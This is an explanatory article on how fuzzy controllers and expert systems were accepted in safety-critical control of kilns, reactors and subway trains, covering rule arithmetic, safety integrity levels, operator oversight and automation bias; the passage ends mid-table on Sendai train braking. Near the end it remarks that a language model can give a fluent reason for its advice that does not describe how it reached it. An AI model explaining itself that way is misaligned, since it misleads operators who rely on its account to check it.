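# How fuzzy control and expert systems were made acceptable in safety-critical control

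## Fuzzy controllers, expert systems and what safety-critical control demands

Safety-critical control is the automatic control of equipment that can kill people or do serious damage when it malfunctions, such as trains, chemical plants, railway signals and nuclear reactors. From the 1970s to the 1990s, engineers brought two techniques from artificial intelligence into this field, fuzzy controllers and expert systems. A fuzzy controller turns measurements into degrees of membership in classes such as "too fast", applies if-then rules to them, and blends the results into one command. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying stored if-then rules from human specialists. In both techniques, the set of rules is called the rule base.

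A fuzzy controller drove the trains on the subway line that opened in Sendai, Japan, in 1987, and the Austrian railway signalling system ELEKTRA used a rule-based program to check its commands. The names of these techniques were unlikely to reassure safety engineers. "Fuzzy" suggests imprecision, in a profession that works with exact limits, and "expert system" suggests software that imitates human judgement. The techniques were accepted partly because they are simpler than their names suggest, and partly because of what safety engineers require of any controller, whatever technique it uses.

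### How a fuzzy controller computes

The survey *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990) divides a fuzzy controller into four parts. The first converts measurements into degrees of membership in fuzzy classes. A knowledge base holds the rules and the definitions of the classes, a decision-making logic applies the rules, and a last stage converts the result into a single number that a valve or motor can use.

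An invented example shows all four at work. Suppose a controller adjusts the fuel supply to a kiln using two inputs, the error, which is the kiln's temperature minus the target, and the trend, which is how fast the temperature is climbing. The class "on target" has a membership of 1 when the error is zero, falling in a straight line to 0 at 20 degrees either side. Membership of "too hot" rises from 0 when the error is zero to 1 at 20 degrees, then returns to 0 at 40. On a graph, the classes are overlapping triangles. For the trend, "steady" has a membership of 1 when the temperature isn't changing and falls to 0 at 4 degrees per minute in either direction. Membership of "rising" is 0 when the temperature isn't changing, peaks at 1 at 4 degrees per minute and returns to 0 at 8.

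Now the kiln is 15 degrees above target and climbing at 1.6 degrees per minute. The error of 15 belongs to "on target" with degree 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 and to "too hot" with degree 15/20 = 0.75. The trend belongs to "steady" with degree 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.6 and to "rising" with degree 0.4. The 0.75 expresses how well the words "too hot" fit an error of 15 degrees. These membership degrees are not probabilities, because nobody is in doubt about the temperature.

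Each rule joins a class of error and a class of trend with "and". A common convention is to give the pair the smaller of its two membership values, since a combined statement can be no truer than its less true part.

| If the error is | and the trend is | then cut the fuel by | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| on target (0.25) | steady (0.6) | 0% | 0.25 |
| on target (0.25) | rising (0.4) | 5% | 0.25 |
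| too hot (0.75) | steady (0.6) | 5% | 0.6 |
| too hot (0.75) | rising (0.4) | 10% | 0.4 |

All four rules apply at once, to different degrees. The controller takes the average of their commands, weighted by strength:

(0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10) ÷ (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 8.25 ÷ 1.5 = 5.5

The words in the rules are vague, but the arithmetic turns them into an exact command, a fuel cut of 5.5%, before anything reaches the valve.

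Two properties of this calculation matter to a safety engineer. An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers averaged, so this controller cannot cut the fuel by more than 10% in one step. The command also changes gradually as the error changes. If the error is 16 degrees instead of 15, the cut becomes 5.7%, whereas a simple switch set at 15.5 degrees would jump from one setting to another.

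The calculation fails at an error of 45 degrees, where the memberships in "on target" and "too hot" are both zero, so no rule applies and the formula divides zero by zero. A working design would hold "too hot" at 1 for every error above 20 degrees and add classes for a kiln that is too cold or cooling. Lee calls the property of always having a suitable action "completeness", and describes designers adding a rule wherever the best match falls below some level, such as 0.5.

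A subtler difficulty is that the theory leaves some choices to the designer. Multiplying the two memberships, instead of taking the smaller, is an equally acceptable way to interpret "and", and it gives a cut of 5.75%. Another widespread method draws each command as a triangle too, slices off its top at the height of the rule's strength, and finds the balance point of the remaining areas. A triangle of width *w* sliced at height *h* has area *w*(*h* − *h*²/2), and triangles of equal width give a cut of 5.43%. The differences are small here but could be larger in other cases. Designers tried settings and adjusted them, and Lee conceded that in 1990 there was still no systematic procedure for designing a fuzzy controller.

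The rules usually came from people. According to Lee, the most common method was for experts to describe their practice in words, and the operating manual of a cement kiln is the typical example. Some designers questioned operators with a prepared questionnaire, or worked out the rules from records of what operators did. Others derived them from a rough model of the plant. A few controllers generated or changed their own rules from experience, including a model car that the engineer Michio Sugeno trained to park.

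### How an expert system chains rules

An expert system works more with statements than with quantities. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey that the US National Bureau of Standards prepared for NASA, lists three components. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, the working memory holds information about the current case, and the inference procedure, or inference engine, selects which rule to apply next. Because the rules are separate from the program that applies them, an engineer can in principle change the system's behaviour by adding or deleting a rule without changing the rest of the code.

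Nuclear power was an early customer. Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, described an expert system under development at the company EG&G Idaho to help operators diagnose accidents. One of those accidents is a break in a pipe of the circuit that carries heat away from the reactor core. The four rules below are a much simplified illustration of how a program could recognise such a break, and are not taken from REACTOR:

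1. If the pressure in the cooling circuit is falling and its water level is falling, then the circuit is losing water.
2. If the circuit is losing water and the humidity in the building is rising, then the leak is inside the building.
3. If the leak is inside the building and the refill pump cannot restore the level, then a pipe has broken.
4. If a pipe has broken, then advise the operator to confirm that the reactor has shut down and that emergency cooling is running.

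Suppose the instruments show falling pressure, a falling level, rising humidity and a refill pump at full output with no effect. The inference engine compares these facts with the "if" side of each rule. Only rule 1 matches completely, so the engine adds "the circuit is losing water" to the working memory. That fact meets the last condition of rule 2, rule 2's conclusion does the same for rule 3, and rule 3's conclusion triggers the advice in rule 4. Engineers call this forward chaining because it runs from data to conclusions.

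Backward chaining starts with a possible conclusion, such as "a pipe has broken", and works back to the evidence for it. The engine finds that rule 3 would establish the break. Rule 3 requires a leak inside the building, which rule 2 can establish, and rule 2 depends on rule 1, whose conditions the engine can check against the instruments. Gevarter notes that forward chaining without guidance derives everything it can, needed or not, and that backward chaining can face an explosion of combinations when several conditions must hold together. These problems matter in a control room with only minutes, or less, to spare.

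Expert knowledge is often uncertain, so many systems attached a number to each rule to show how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. In a simple scheme, the engine multiplies the numbers along the chain of rules. If rule 2 had a value of 0.9, rule 3 had a value of 0.8, and everything else were certain, the finding of a broken pipe would have a value of 0.72. Most systems could also display the rules behind an answer so the user could dispute it.

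If the humidity sensor in the example is dead, rule 2 never applies and neither do the rules after it. The operator gets no advice about a broken pipe and no warning that advice is missing.

### How both differ from a learned model

A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. A network controlling the kiln would take in the same error and trend and output a fuel command. It would compute that command using hundreds or thousands of numerical weights, which a training procedure had adjusted until the commands looked right on the training examples. No single weight would correspond to anything a kiln operator would recognise.

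The clearest difference between a rule base and a trained system is therefore authorship, because someone can usually explain why each line of a rule base is there. In *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) writes that a trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review its code the way they review conventional software. For reasons like these, Lundteigen reads the current edition of the main safety standard as ruling out artificial intelligence.

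Size is another difference, though a looser one. A fuzzy controller with seven classes on each of two inputs has at most 49 rules. Lee describes designers dividing each input into a limited number of levels, 13 in one example, and calculating every command in advance. With two such inputs, the controller's whole behaviour fits in a table of 169 numbers, and an engineer can check each one. Expert systems were larger. Gevarter quotes the researcher Richard Duda's estimate that most held hundreds of rules, which took weeks or months of interviews to collect. Hundreds of interacting rules are not easy to grasp as a whole, even if each is readable, but they are still far fewer than the billions of weights in a large language model.

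The third difference, repeatability, does not always hold. A fuzzy controller with fixed rules gives the same command whenever it receives the same inputs, and an expert system with fixed rules reaches the same conclusion from the same facts. A neural network is also repeatable if its weights are fixed and its software adds no randomness, but there is no practical way to predict, from reading the network, how it will respond to an input that nobody has tried. Some fuzzy controllers were not repeatable. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it operates, so it may respond differently to the same reading a month later.

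"Learned model" also covers two things that a safety engineer would treat very differently. A learned controller for one physical process, such as the kiln network, has a fixed list of numerical inputs and one or two outputs with known limits. Engineers can describe the physics of the plant it controls and list the plant's dangers. A general-purpose language-model agent reads and writes text and acts through other software, such as by running code, sending email or buying things. Its input can be anything someone puts on a web page. It commonly picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Often there is no single plant around it and no agreed condition in which everything is safe. A practice that makes sense for the kiln network may therefore not apply to the agent.

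### Hazards, safe states and protection

Safety engineering starts with the equipment rather than the controller. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the spinning drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the drum turns. Engineers look for such events in workshops with designers, operators and maintenance staff. For each event, they assess how often it could happen and how bad the outcome could be, then compare that risk with what the company, the authorities or the public will accept.

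Many hazards can be dealt with by bringing the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which it can do no harm. A stopped train is the standard example. Brazendale, of the UK Health and Safety Executive, gives two more: cutting the power to a machine's motor, and opening a valve to relieve pressure. A safe state can take effort to maintain. Nelson points out that a reactor needs cooling after it has shut down, because radioactive decay in the core keeps producing heat. Some equipment, such as an aircraft at cruising height, has no safe state it can reach quickly.

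The work is therefore divided between two systems. The normal control system keeps the equipment doing its job, minute by minute. The protection system is separate equipment that takes no action on most days, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensor to detect excessive speed or temperature, its own logic unit to decide whether to act, and its own actuator to cut the power or open the valve. The kiln's fuzzy controller would belong to the control system, and if it failed and overheated the kiln, a protection system could shut off the fuel.

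Control and safety functions are not always clearly separate. Lundteigen notes that in railway signalling, and in much machinery, safety depends on a control function that works continuously. A signalling system creates a danger as soon as it sets a wrong route, so the control function itself has to meet the safety requirements. An AI technique in a signalling system therefore has to meet stricter requirements than one that adjusts the fuel in a kiln.

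### Safety integrity levels

The more risk a safety function must remove, the more reliable it has to be. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, expresses this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Lundteigen gives the range for each level in two forms. For a function needed less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often, or all the time, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

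| SIL | Probability of failure when needed (rare demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

As an example of how the rare-demand column works, suppose a plant gets into a dangerous condition once a year and its protection function fails on 1 occasion in 200, which is within SIL 2. The dangerous condition then gets past the protection about once in 200 years. The level applies to one function, such as "shut the fuel valve when the kiln passes its temperature limit", and not to a whole computer. Many railway signalling functions carry SIL 4, but some other industries refuse to use that level because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that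 reliable.

In the continuous-demand column, even the lenient end of SIL 4 allows only one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or roughly 11,400 years of running, and no manufacturer can test for that long. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware from the known failure rates of its parts. This calculation does not work for rules and software, because they do not wear out. Brazendale separates random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification or design that cause a failure whenever the triggering circumstances occur. A wrong rule in a rule base is a systematic fault. Installing a second computer with the same rules gives no protection against it, since both computers will make the same mistake together. Brazendale calls faults that affect duplicated equipment in this way the limiting factor on what a safety system can achieve.

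As the SIL rises, the standard also demands more of the methods used to specify, write and check the software. The draft that Brazendale described in the 1990s made no recommendation on mathematical specification methods at SIL 1, recommended them at SIL 2 and 3, and strongly recommended them at SIL 4.

### Checking the system, and who does the checking

Most of this effort consists of verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether it does what its users need. Verifying the kiln controller includes feeding in an error of 15 and a trend of 1.6 and confirming that it responds with a cut of 5.5%. Validating it includes finding out whether that cut keeps the kiln from overheating, which even careful verification cannot show.

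Safety engineers apply both verification and validation at every stage. They draw the usual scheme as a V. The left arm goes down from the overall requirements through the software's structure to the individual modules and the code. The right arm goes back up through tests of the modules, the combined modules and the finished system. Engineers verify each step against the one before it and validate the results against the requirements at the same height on the opposite arm.

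Rule-based systems are hard to fit into the V because it depends on a specification written before the program. For an expert system, the nearest thing to a specification was often the specialist's knowledge, which no one had written down before the rule base was built. A team could show that the program applied its rules correctly and still have no independent document against which to check the rules themselves. In a review of a decade of growth in systems that advised reactor operators, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called expert systems very powerful tools but told nuclear users to be careful about validation, verification and human factors.

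The last demand is that someone outside the project should review the work. IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries call this a functional safety assessment, and companies often hire an outside firm for it. Lundteigen describes assessors who interview the staff and check samples of the main documents, asking whether the methods suited the task and whether the team overlooked anything. The process-industry standard requires one assessment before start-up and more at regular intervals, for example every five years, while the plant runs. Assessors rely on a written record that a stranger can follow, rather than repeating the engineering, so they can assess little of an automatic controller that nobody can explain in writing.

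Much of the suspicion of fuzzy controllers and expert systems applied to software in general. Before the 1980s, the logic in safety systems consisted of electrical relays, which engineers could trace by hand. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recalls, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to follow than relays, its faults could stay hidden for years, and it was too easy to change. There was also no accepted way to develop it yet.

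### From 1965 to 1998

Lotfi Zadeh, at the University of California, Berkeley, published the theory of fuzzy sets in 1965, to a sceptical reception, and argued for using it in control in 1972. Two years later Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian, in London, ran a small steam engine with fuzzy rules. They had turned to written rules after a learning program failed to master the engine before its water ran out. Lee's list of milestones also includes work on cement kilns in 1977 and predictive fuzzy control in 1983, which engineers applied to trains. Expert systems stayed in university laboratories through the 1970s but were starting to reach commercial use by 1982, when Nelson's paper on REACTOR appeared. The Sendai line opened in July 1987, and by 1990 Lee could cite fuzzy control of lifts, container cranes, car transmissions and nuclear reactors. A draft of the general safety standard, IEC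 61508, was in circulation in 1993, but the International Electrotechnical Commission did not publish the first edition until 1998, so the engineers who put these techniques into kilns and trains had to make their safety case without it.

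## The human operator as the safeguard

Engineers had no standard to follow, so they first relied on the plant's operators. A trained operator could overrule the fuzzy controller's actions or the expert system's advice. This cost little, because the plant already had operators and manual controls. It also seemed safe, because the rules came from operators, who would presumably recognise a bad command.

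### From a steam engine to a cement kiln

The steam engine that Mamdani and Assilian controlled in London was a laboratory model. The controller adjusted the throttle and the heat under the boiler to keep the engine speed and boiler pressure steady. In the doctoral thesis on the project, *Artificial intelligence in the control of real dynamic systems*, Assilian set out to test learning controllers on real equipment because earlier researchers had rarely gone beyond theory and simulation.

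The learning program failed partly because the human operator who trained it by example soon tired and found it hard to turn a verbal strategy into a consistent series of numerical settings. Assilian concluded that the real obstacle was the lack of a way to instruct the machine in words, which fuzzy rules could provide. *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985) gives one such rule, which in plain English is to cut the heat sharply if the pressure is far above target and not already falling quickly.

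Assilian traced a fault in the first version of the rules to a single rule. It closed the throttle when the engine was just below its target speed and accelerating, so the engine could reach the target only slowly. Assilian deleted that rule and one other, changed three of the heating rules and added four. The second version controlled the engine about as well as a conventional controller designed from a mathematical model, and better than the learning controllers. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (reprinted in 1999), Mamdani and Assilian called the result "far better than expected". According to Gaines and Shaw, a learning program that started from the written rules found only worse strategies.

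Assilian also objected on safety grounds to programs that learn without a teacher. Such a program has to try actions to discover what they do, and applying full heat to a boiler already at high pressure could be disastrous.

The idea moved to industry through the Danish company F. L. Smidth, which built cement kilns. These are long, slightly sloping steel tubes that turn once or twice a minute while limestone, clay and sand slide down towards a flame and become clinker, the lumps that are later ground into cement. Engineers had been trying to control kilns with computers and equations since the mid-1960s, but the results were disappointing. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper by an F. L. Smidth engineer, explains why. No instrument could reliably measure the temperature of the material in the hottest part of the tube, clinker quality reflected conditions there only after a long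 delay, and heat flow was very hard to describe mathematically.

Operators ran kilns by watching the clinker tumble on a television screen, following the load on the motor that turned the tube, and checking a clinker sample that staff commonly weighed every hour. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, traces the kiln controller of L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard at F. L. Smidth to two sources, the steam engine experiments and a 1972 textbook for kiln operators. The textbook listed numbered cases. For example, if oxygen was low and the temperatures were normal, the operator should reduce the fuel slightly. If everything was normal, the operator should do nothing, but the book added a warning, "do not get overconfident, and keep all conditions under close observation". A computer could follow the rule for this case, but the operator still had to observe the kiln closely.

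The UNIDO paper includes a simplified version of the controller with two inputs. Free lime is lime that has not combined with the other ingredients, and too much of it means that the clinker is underburnt. Torque is the load on the kiln motor, which tends to rise as the burning zone gets hotter. Together they give nine situations, each with a change in the fuel supply in litres per hour:

| Free lime | Torque rising | Torque constant | Torque dropping |
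|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| OK | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

The top left cell of the table records an operator's judgement that when the clinker is underburnt but the kiln is already getting hotter, the right response is to wait.

In the paper's worked example, free lime fits "high" to degree 0.85 and "OK" to degree 0.07, while torque fits "constant" to degree 0.75 and "dropping" to degree 0.08. The controller weights the command for each pair by the smaller of its two degrees. "High" and "constant" contributes 0.75 × 150, or about 113 litres per hour, "high" and "dropping" contributes 0.08 × 300 = 24, and "OK" and "dropping" contributes 0.07 × 150, or about 11, for a total increase of 148 litres per hour. This version adds the weighted commands without dividing by the sum of the weights, which makes little difference here because the weights add up to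 0.97.

An operator could check this sum by hand and would have had time to do so. The computer read the two inputs every 10 seconds, but it compared them with the nine situations only every 10 minutes and corrected the fuel even less often.

### Handing the kiln back

By 1980 F. L. Smidth had run a few kilns this way as an experiment, and it began selling the system that year. The company's engineer told the UNIDO seminar that the computer was "certainly not any better" at running a kiln than an experienced operator, but that it relieved the operator of much dull routine work. A patent, *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Østergaard and Gadeberg, 1990), put the usual share of on-line control at 85 to 90%. The British cement maker Blue Circle developed a similar rule-based product, LINKman. *ABB-LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT* (Haspel, 1992) reported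 42 installations, with substantial fuel savings and better clinker. These figures come from the suppliers and measure production, not how often an operator caught a dangerous command.

The fuzzy controller was easy to switch off because engineers installed it on top of existing control loops. These simple automatic loops already held fuel, feed and air at set values, which the operator chose. As Jantzen describes it, the fuzzy controller took over choosing the values and normally left the loops running. An operator who switched to manual therefore had to choose the values again, but did not have to work every valve by hand. The operator also decided when to switch, which Jantzen notes could create conflicts.

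Operators had reasons to give the controller a fair trial. *Fuzzy Logic*, a paper on controllers for mineral processing, reports that operating staff accepted such a system more readily because they had helped to write its rules. They also kept the hardest part of the work, which was restarting the kiln after a stoppage. An operator warmed up the kiln, which could take 30 hours after a long repair, and brought production to 70–100% of the normal load before switching the controller on.

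Human operators could serve as the safeguard because kilns are slow. Material takes three to four hours to pass through, so a bad fuel correction does its damage gradually. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that people can take over a failing process by hand if it can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A kiln usually meets that condition. But mistakes also take time to show. A temperature sensor on the burner pipe, for instance, reflected changes in the burning zone only after 10 to 20 minutes.

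### Advisers in the nuclear control room

Operators have less time to act at a reactor, and their mistakes have far worse consequences. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a mechanical fault and operator error led to severe core damage. According to EPRI Journal (1989), someone had to act within about 20 minutes in the worst case at the reactors of the day. Engineers who brought expert systems into this setting mostly gave them no control over the plant. Like Nelson's REACTOR, the systems advised the people who operated the equipment.

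The procedure tracker was the most developed kind of adviser. A nuclear plant's written emergency procedures tell operators what to check, what to do next and when to switch procedures. To follow them on paper, operators must find the right document, read instruments, keep their place and remember conditions that apply throughout, while alarms are sounding. A tracker does the bookkeeping for them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity companies' research body, developed the Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System. Its version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and took in 380 measurements every 8 seconds. It suggested procedures that seemed to fit the state of the plant and recorded the steps operators had taken.

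Unlike other expert systems, trackers had a specification written before the rule base, namely the paper procedure. *Expert systems and nuclear safety*, a 1990 summary of work by EPRI and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), points out that the procedure already contains the knowledge and the rules, so engineers can verify the tracker against it. For example, if a step reads "if the water level is below 2 metres, start pump A; otherwise go to step 12", a tester can enter levels of 1.9 and 2.1 metres and confirm that the program points to the pump for the first and to step 12 for the second. When EPRI verified its tracker in a similar way, the checks produced findings in both the rules and the program that applied them.

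This kind of verification cannot reveal a mistake in the procedure itself or show whether crews cope better with the tracker than without it, so engineers also test the system with operators. In *Testing an expert system*, Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues (1988) describe running control room crews through accident sequences on plant simulators, with and without EPRI's tracker, and measuring their responses.

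In 1995 the NRC published a comparison of paper procedures with a computerised system called COPMA-II. Eight teams of two operators trained with both on a scaled-down reactor facility, and each team then handled one accident scenario with paper and another with the computer. In the accidents, the teams made half as many errors with COPMA-II but started procedures faster on paper. In normal operation the two methods did not differ in speed or errors, and the operators' ratings of their mental workload showed no consistent difference. Eight teams is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible, because it is harder to keep one's place in a procedure during an accident than in normal operation.

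According to the 1990 summary, these tests should confirm that the human keeps the "locus of control", meaning that the person decides what happens next and the program informs that decision. One practical reason for this is that no procedure covers everything. In a 1994 study for the NRC, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis analysed 38 simulator runs of two difficult emergencies, with up to 11 crews from each of two plants. They found several points where the procedures did not fully cover the situation and crews coped by working out for themselves what was wrong and planning a response. A tracker that carried out the procedure automatically would have missed those problems.

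The owners of the Beznau nuclear plant in Switzerland changed how the crew worked as well as the equipment. The trade publication NS Energy reports that the Swiss regulator approved a computerised procedure system, Compro, for the main control room in 2000, after three years of use in the training simulator. With paper procedures, the shift supervisor read out each step and asked the operators at the control boards for the readings. Compro gave the supervisor those readings directly, so the owners let the board operators assess the plant independently, using a new alarm system and graphic displays, while the supervisor worked through the procedure.

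The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) reports that crews who trained with these systems liked them and had a lighter workload, and that in some cases they correctly redirected the computer to a different part of the procedure. The researchers saw a possible gain in safety, because two people who use different information are less likely to make the same mistake. But reading steps aloud had forced the crew to talk, and the researchers saw a risk that with Compro, crew members could come to understand the situation differently without noticing. The study had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much safer the arrangement was.

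### Noticing, time, skill and independence

When the machine makes a dangerous mistake, the operator can prevent an accident only if they notice the mistake, have time to act, still know how to run the plant, and trust other evidence over the machine's output. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds nine times in ten when the ones before it hold. The operator then fails to prevent about one accident in three (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows no more than one failure in ten. To meet that limit, each condition would have to hold at least 97.4% of the time.

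The argument is weakest on whether the operator will notice a fault. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concludes that machines have to watch for rare faults and sound an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a written log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a kiln is losing heat and the controller keeps adding fuel, the temperature looks normal until the controller can add no more. Kiln staff at least had a regular reason to look, since the controller depended on clinker measurements that someone usually made by hand. The user of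 an expert system may get no such prompt. If the system fails to give advice, as with the dead humidity sensor in the pipe-break example, the user sees the same thing as when nothing is wrong with the plant.

The time available depends mainly on the plant. Designers can estimate it by subtracting the time before the first alarm from the longest delay the plant can tolerate. Bainbridge says that some faults in a pressurised water reactor develop within seconds, and for those she accepts only a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the process. Even a longer period may be too short. Bainbridge notes that operators about to take over a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it is doing. A reactor of 1989 might allow only 20 minutes. A crew already on shift knows something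 about the state of the plant, but a supervisor called in from elsewhere may not.

Operators' skills decline with disuse. In studies that Bainbridge reviews, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent a year watching the process rather than controlling it may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over just when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. She proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

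Operators got such practice on the kiln by accident, because they started it by hand and ran it for the 10 to 15% of the time that the controller was off. Østergaard and Gadeberg then patented a method that removed much of this practice by letting the controller take over at 30 to 35% of normal load and bring the kiln up to full production. They had good reason to automate start-up, when a kiln was at considerable risk of damage. But as the controller got better at this difficult phase, fewer people could manage it by hand. Bainbridge concluded more generally that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

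The remaining danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to assume all is well because the machine has raised no alarm. The Beznau crews who redirected their computer show that operators can resist it, but they were in a training simulator with researchers watching, and conditions differ at the end of a quiet night shift. Crews also come to trust a system that halves errors, as COPMA-II did, and then have less reason to check for the times it is wrong.

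Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control. The operators' power to overrule the computer protects the plant only if they use it at the right moments, and Bainbridge doubted that they could recognise those moments. She argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job, asking the same humans to judge the computer's decisions gives them "an impossible task".

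As a partial solution, Bainbridge proposed that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if another method would perform better. The nine-cell kiln controller easily meets this condition. An operator can't follow a 601-rule tracker as a whole, but can compare the step it suggests with the page.

### When the machine is a learned model

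Replacing the rules with a learned model does not make a kiln respond faster, so the operator has as much time to intervene as before. The cement industry tried learned models early. World Cement's *High level control in cement production* reports that in 2001 the German company Powitec ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without manual intervention. Its controller, which the article describes as a black box, adapted itself, used camera images of the flame and predicted the free lime. But by 2020 many cement companies had gone back to fuzzy control, which the article describes as more robust, and kept predictive models to estimate quantities that are hard to measure.

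The model estimates the free lime, and readable rules determine how to adjust the fuel. This division of labour preserves much of the old safeguard, because people can still read the rules and later check the estimate against a laboratory sample. It also creates a new weakness, because if the operator has only the estimate that the controller uses, a wrong value affects both the operator's judgment and the controller's action.

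Mistakes are harder to notice when a learned model chooses the commands itself. A controller built from operators' rules does roughly what an operator would do, so an odd command is a warning. An odd command from a learned model may instead be a good solution that no operator would have tried. If operators overrule every surprising command, they lose the benefit of the model, but if they get used to letting surprises pass, they are no longer checking it. Bainbridge's remedy, having the computer make decisions in a way the operator can follow, is not available either, because a person cannot follow a decision through thousands of weights.

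Advisers are changing in a similar direction. Fixed emergency procedures make operators search past steps that do not apply, so some designers want the computer to adapt the procedure to the state of the plant. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, a discussion paper from a Norwegian institute, warn that such procedures could significantly affect safety through their effect on operators. Adaptive procedures are also harder to verify, because a tester has to check every version the program might produce instead of comparing the program with one paper procedure line by line.

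If a language model writes the steps in its own words, reviewers cannot check every version it might produce. The model can also give a fluent reason for its advice that does not describe how it reached that advice, whereas an expert system could display the rules it had used. A more cautious design would have the model find the approved procedure and show the operator the original page. The paper procedure would remain the reference, but the model could pick the wrong page, and catching that error would depend on the operator knowing the procedures well enough to notice it.

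## Keeping the protection system separate from the controller

Engineers who put fuzzy controllers into trains and reactors left the safety task to a separate protection system, which can always override the controller. They chose a device for this task because an operator may fail to notice a fault or may have lost the skill to deal with it, and a device that compares a speed with a limit has neither problem. Its job is also simpler than the controller's, and regulators already understand it.

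If a separate protection system works, nobody has to prove that the new controller is safe. A wrong rule in the controller may make a train jerk or shut down a reactor unnecessarily, but it causes an accident only if the protection system also fails.

### Fuzzy driving on the Sendai subway

When the Sendai line opened in 1987, it had 16 stations and 19 trains. *仙台市地下鉄の鉄道トータルシステム* (佐藤, 大島 and colleagues, 1988), a joint paper by the city's transport bureau and Hitachi, explains that the city expected fewer passengers than a metropolis would have and wanted to attract them with good service while holding down costs. Hitachi supplied a fuzzy controller that drove each train between stations, which left the driver, the only crew member, free to deal with anything unusual.

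The hardest part of the job is stopping the train at the right place. *A Fuzzy Control for Train Automatic Stop Control* (Yasunobu, Miyamoto and Ihara, 2002), the English version of a 1983 paper by Hitachi engineers, lists the reasons. The brakes may be 30% stronger or weaker than nominal, depending on the brake pads, the air pressure and the weight of the train. Slopes along the route change the effect of the brakes. Speed is measured only in steps of 0.36 km/h.

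Earlier automatic systems followed a target speed curve using PID control, a standard method that adjusts a command based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Real trains kept departing from the curve, so the controller kept changing the brake setting, or notch, and passengers felt each change. A skilled driver holds one notch, judges where the train will stop, and changes the notch only if the train would stop in the wrong place.

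Yasunobu and colleagues turned this habit into a method they called predictive fuzzy control. An ordinary fuzzy rule links a situation to a command, such as cutting the fuel when the kiln is too hot. With a predictive rule, the controller first calculates what a command would do. One of Hitachi's rules, in plain English, is "if keeping the present notch will stop the train well, keep it". Ten times a second, the controller calculates where the train would stop if it kept the present notch or moved up to three notches either way. It scores each result for stopping accuracy and comfort, gives each rule the lowest of its scores, and issues the command of the highest-scoring rule. It does not average the commands, because the brake has no setting between notches 4 and 5.

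This invented example applies the paper's formulas for choosing whether to keep or change the brake notch. Suppose the tolerance for a good stop is 20 cm, and the train is about 3 metres from the mark, braking in notch 4 and on course to overshoot by 60 cm. For keeping the notch, the stopping score is 1 if the error is within the tolerance. Otherwise it is the tolerance divided by the error, which here gives 20/60 = 0.33. For changing the notch, the score is the tolerance divided by the sum of the error and the tolerance, which is stricter because it reaches 1 only if the train would stop exactly at the mark. A change must also be comfortable. The comfort score stays at 0 for one second after a one-notch change, then rises to 1 over the next half second, so it is 0.8 if the last change was 1.4 seconds ago.

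| Brake notch | Predicted stop | Stopping score | Comfort score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 cm past the mark | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 4 (no change) | 60 cm past the mark | 0.33 | not used | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 cm short | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
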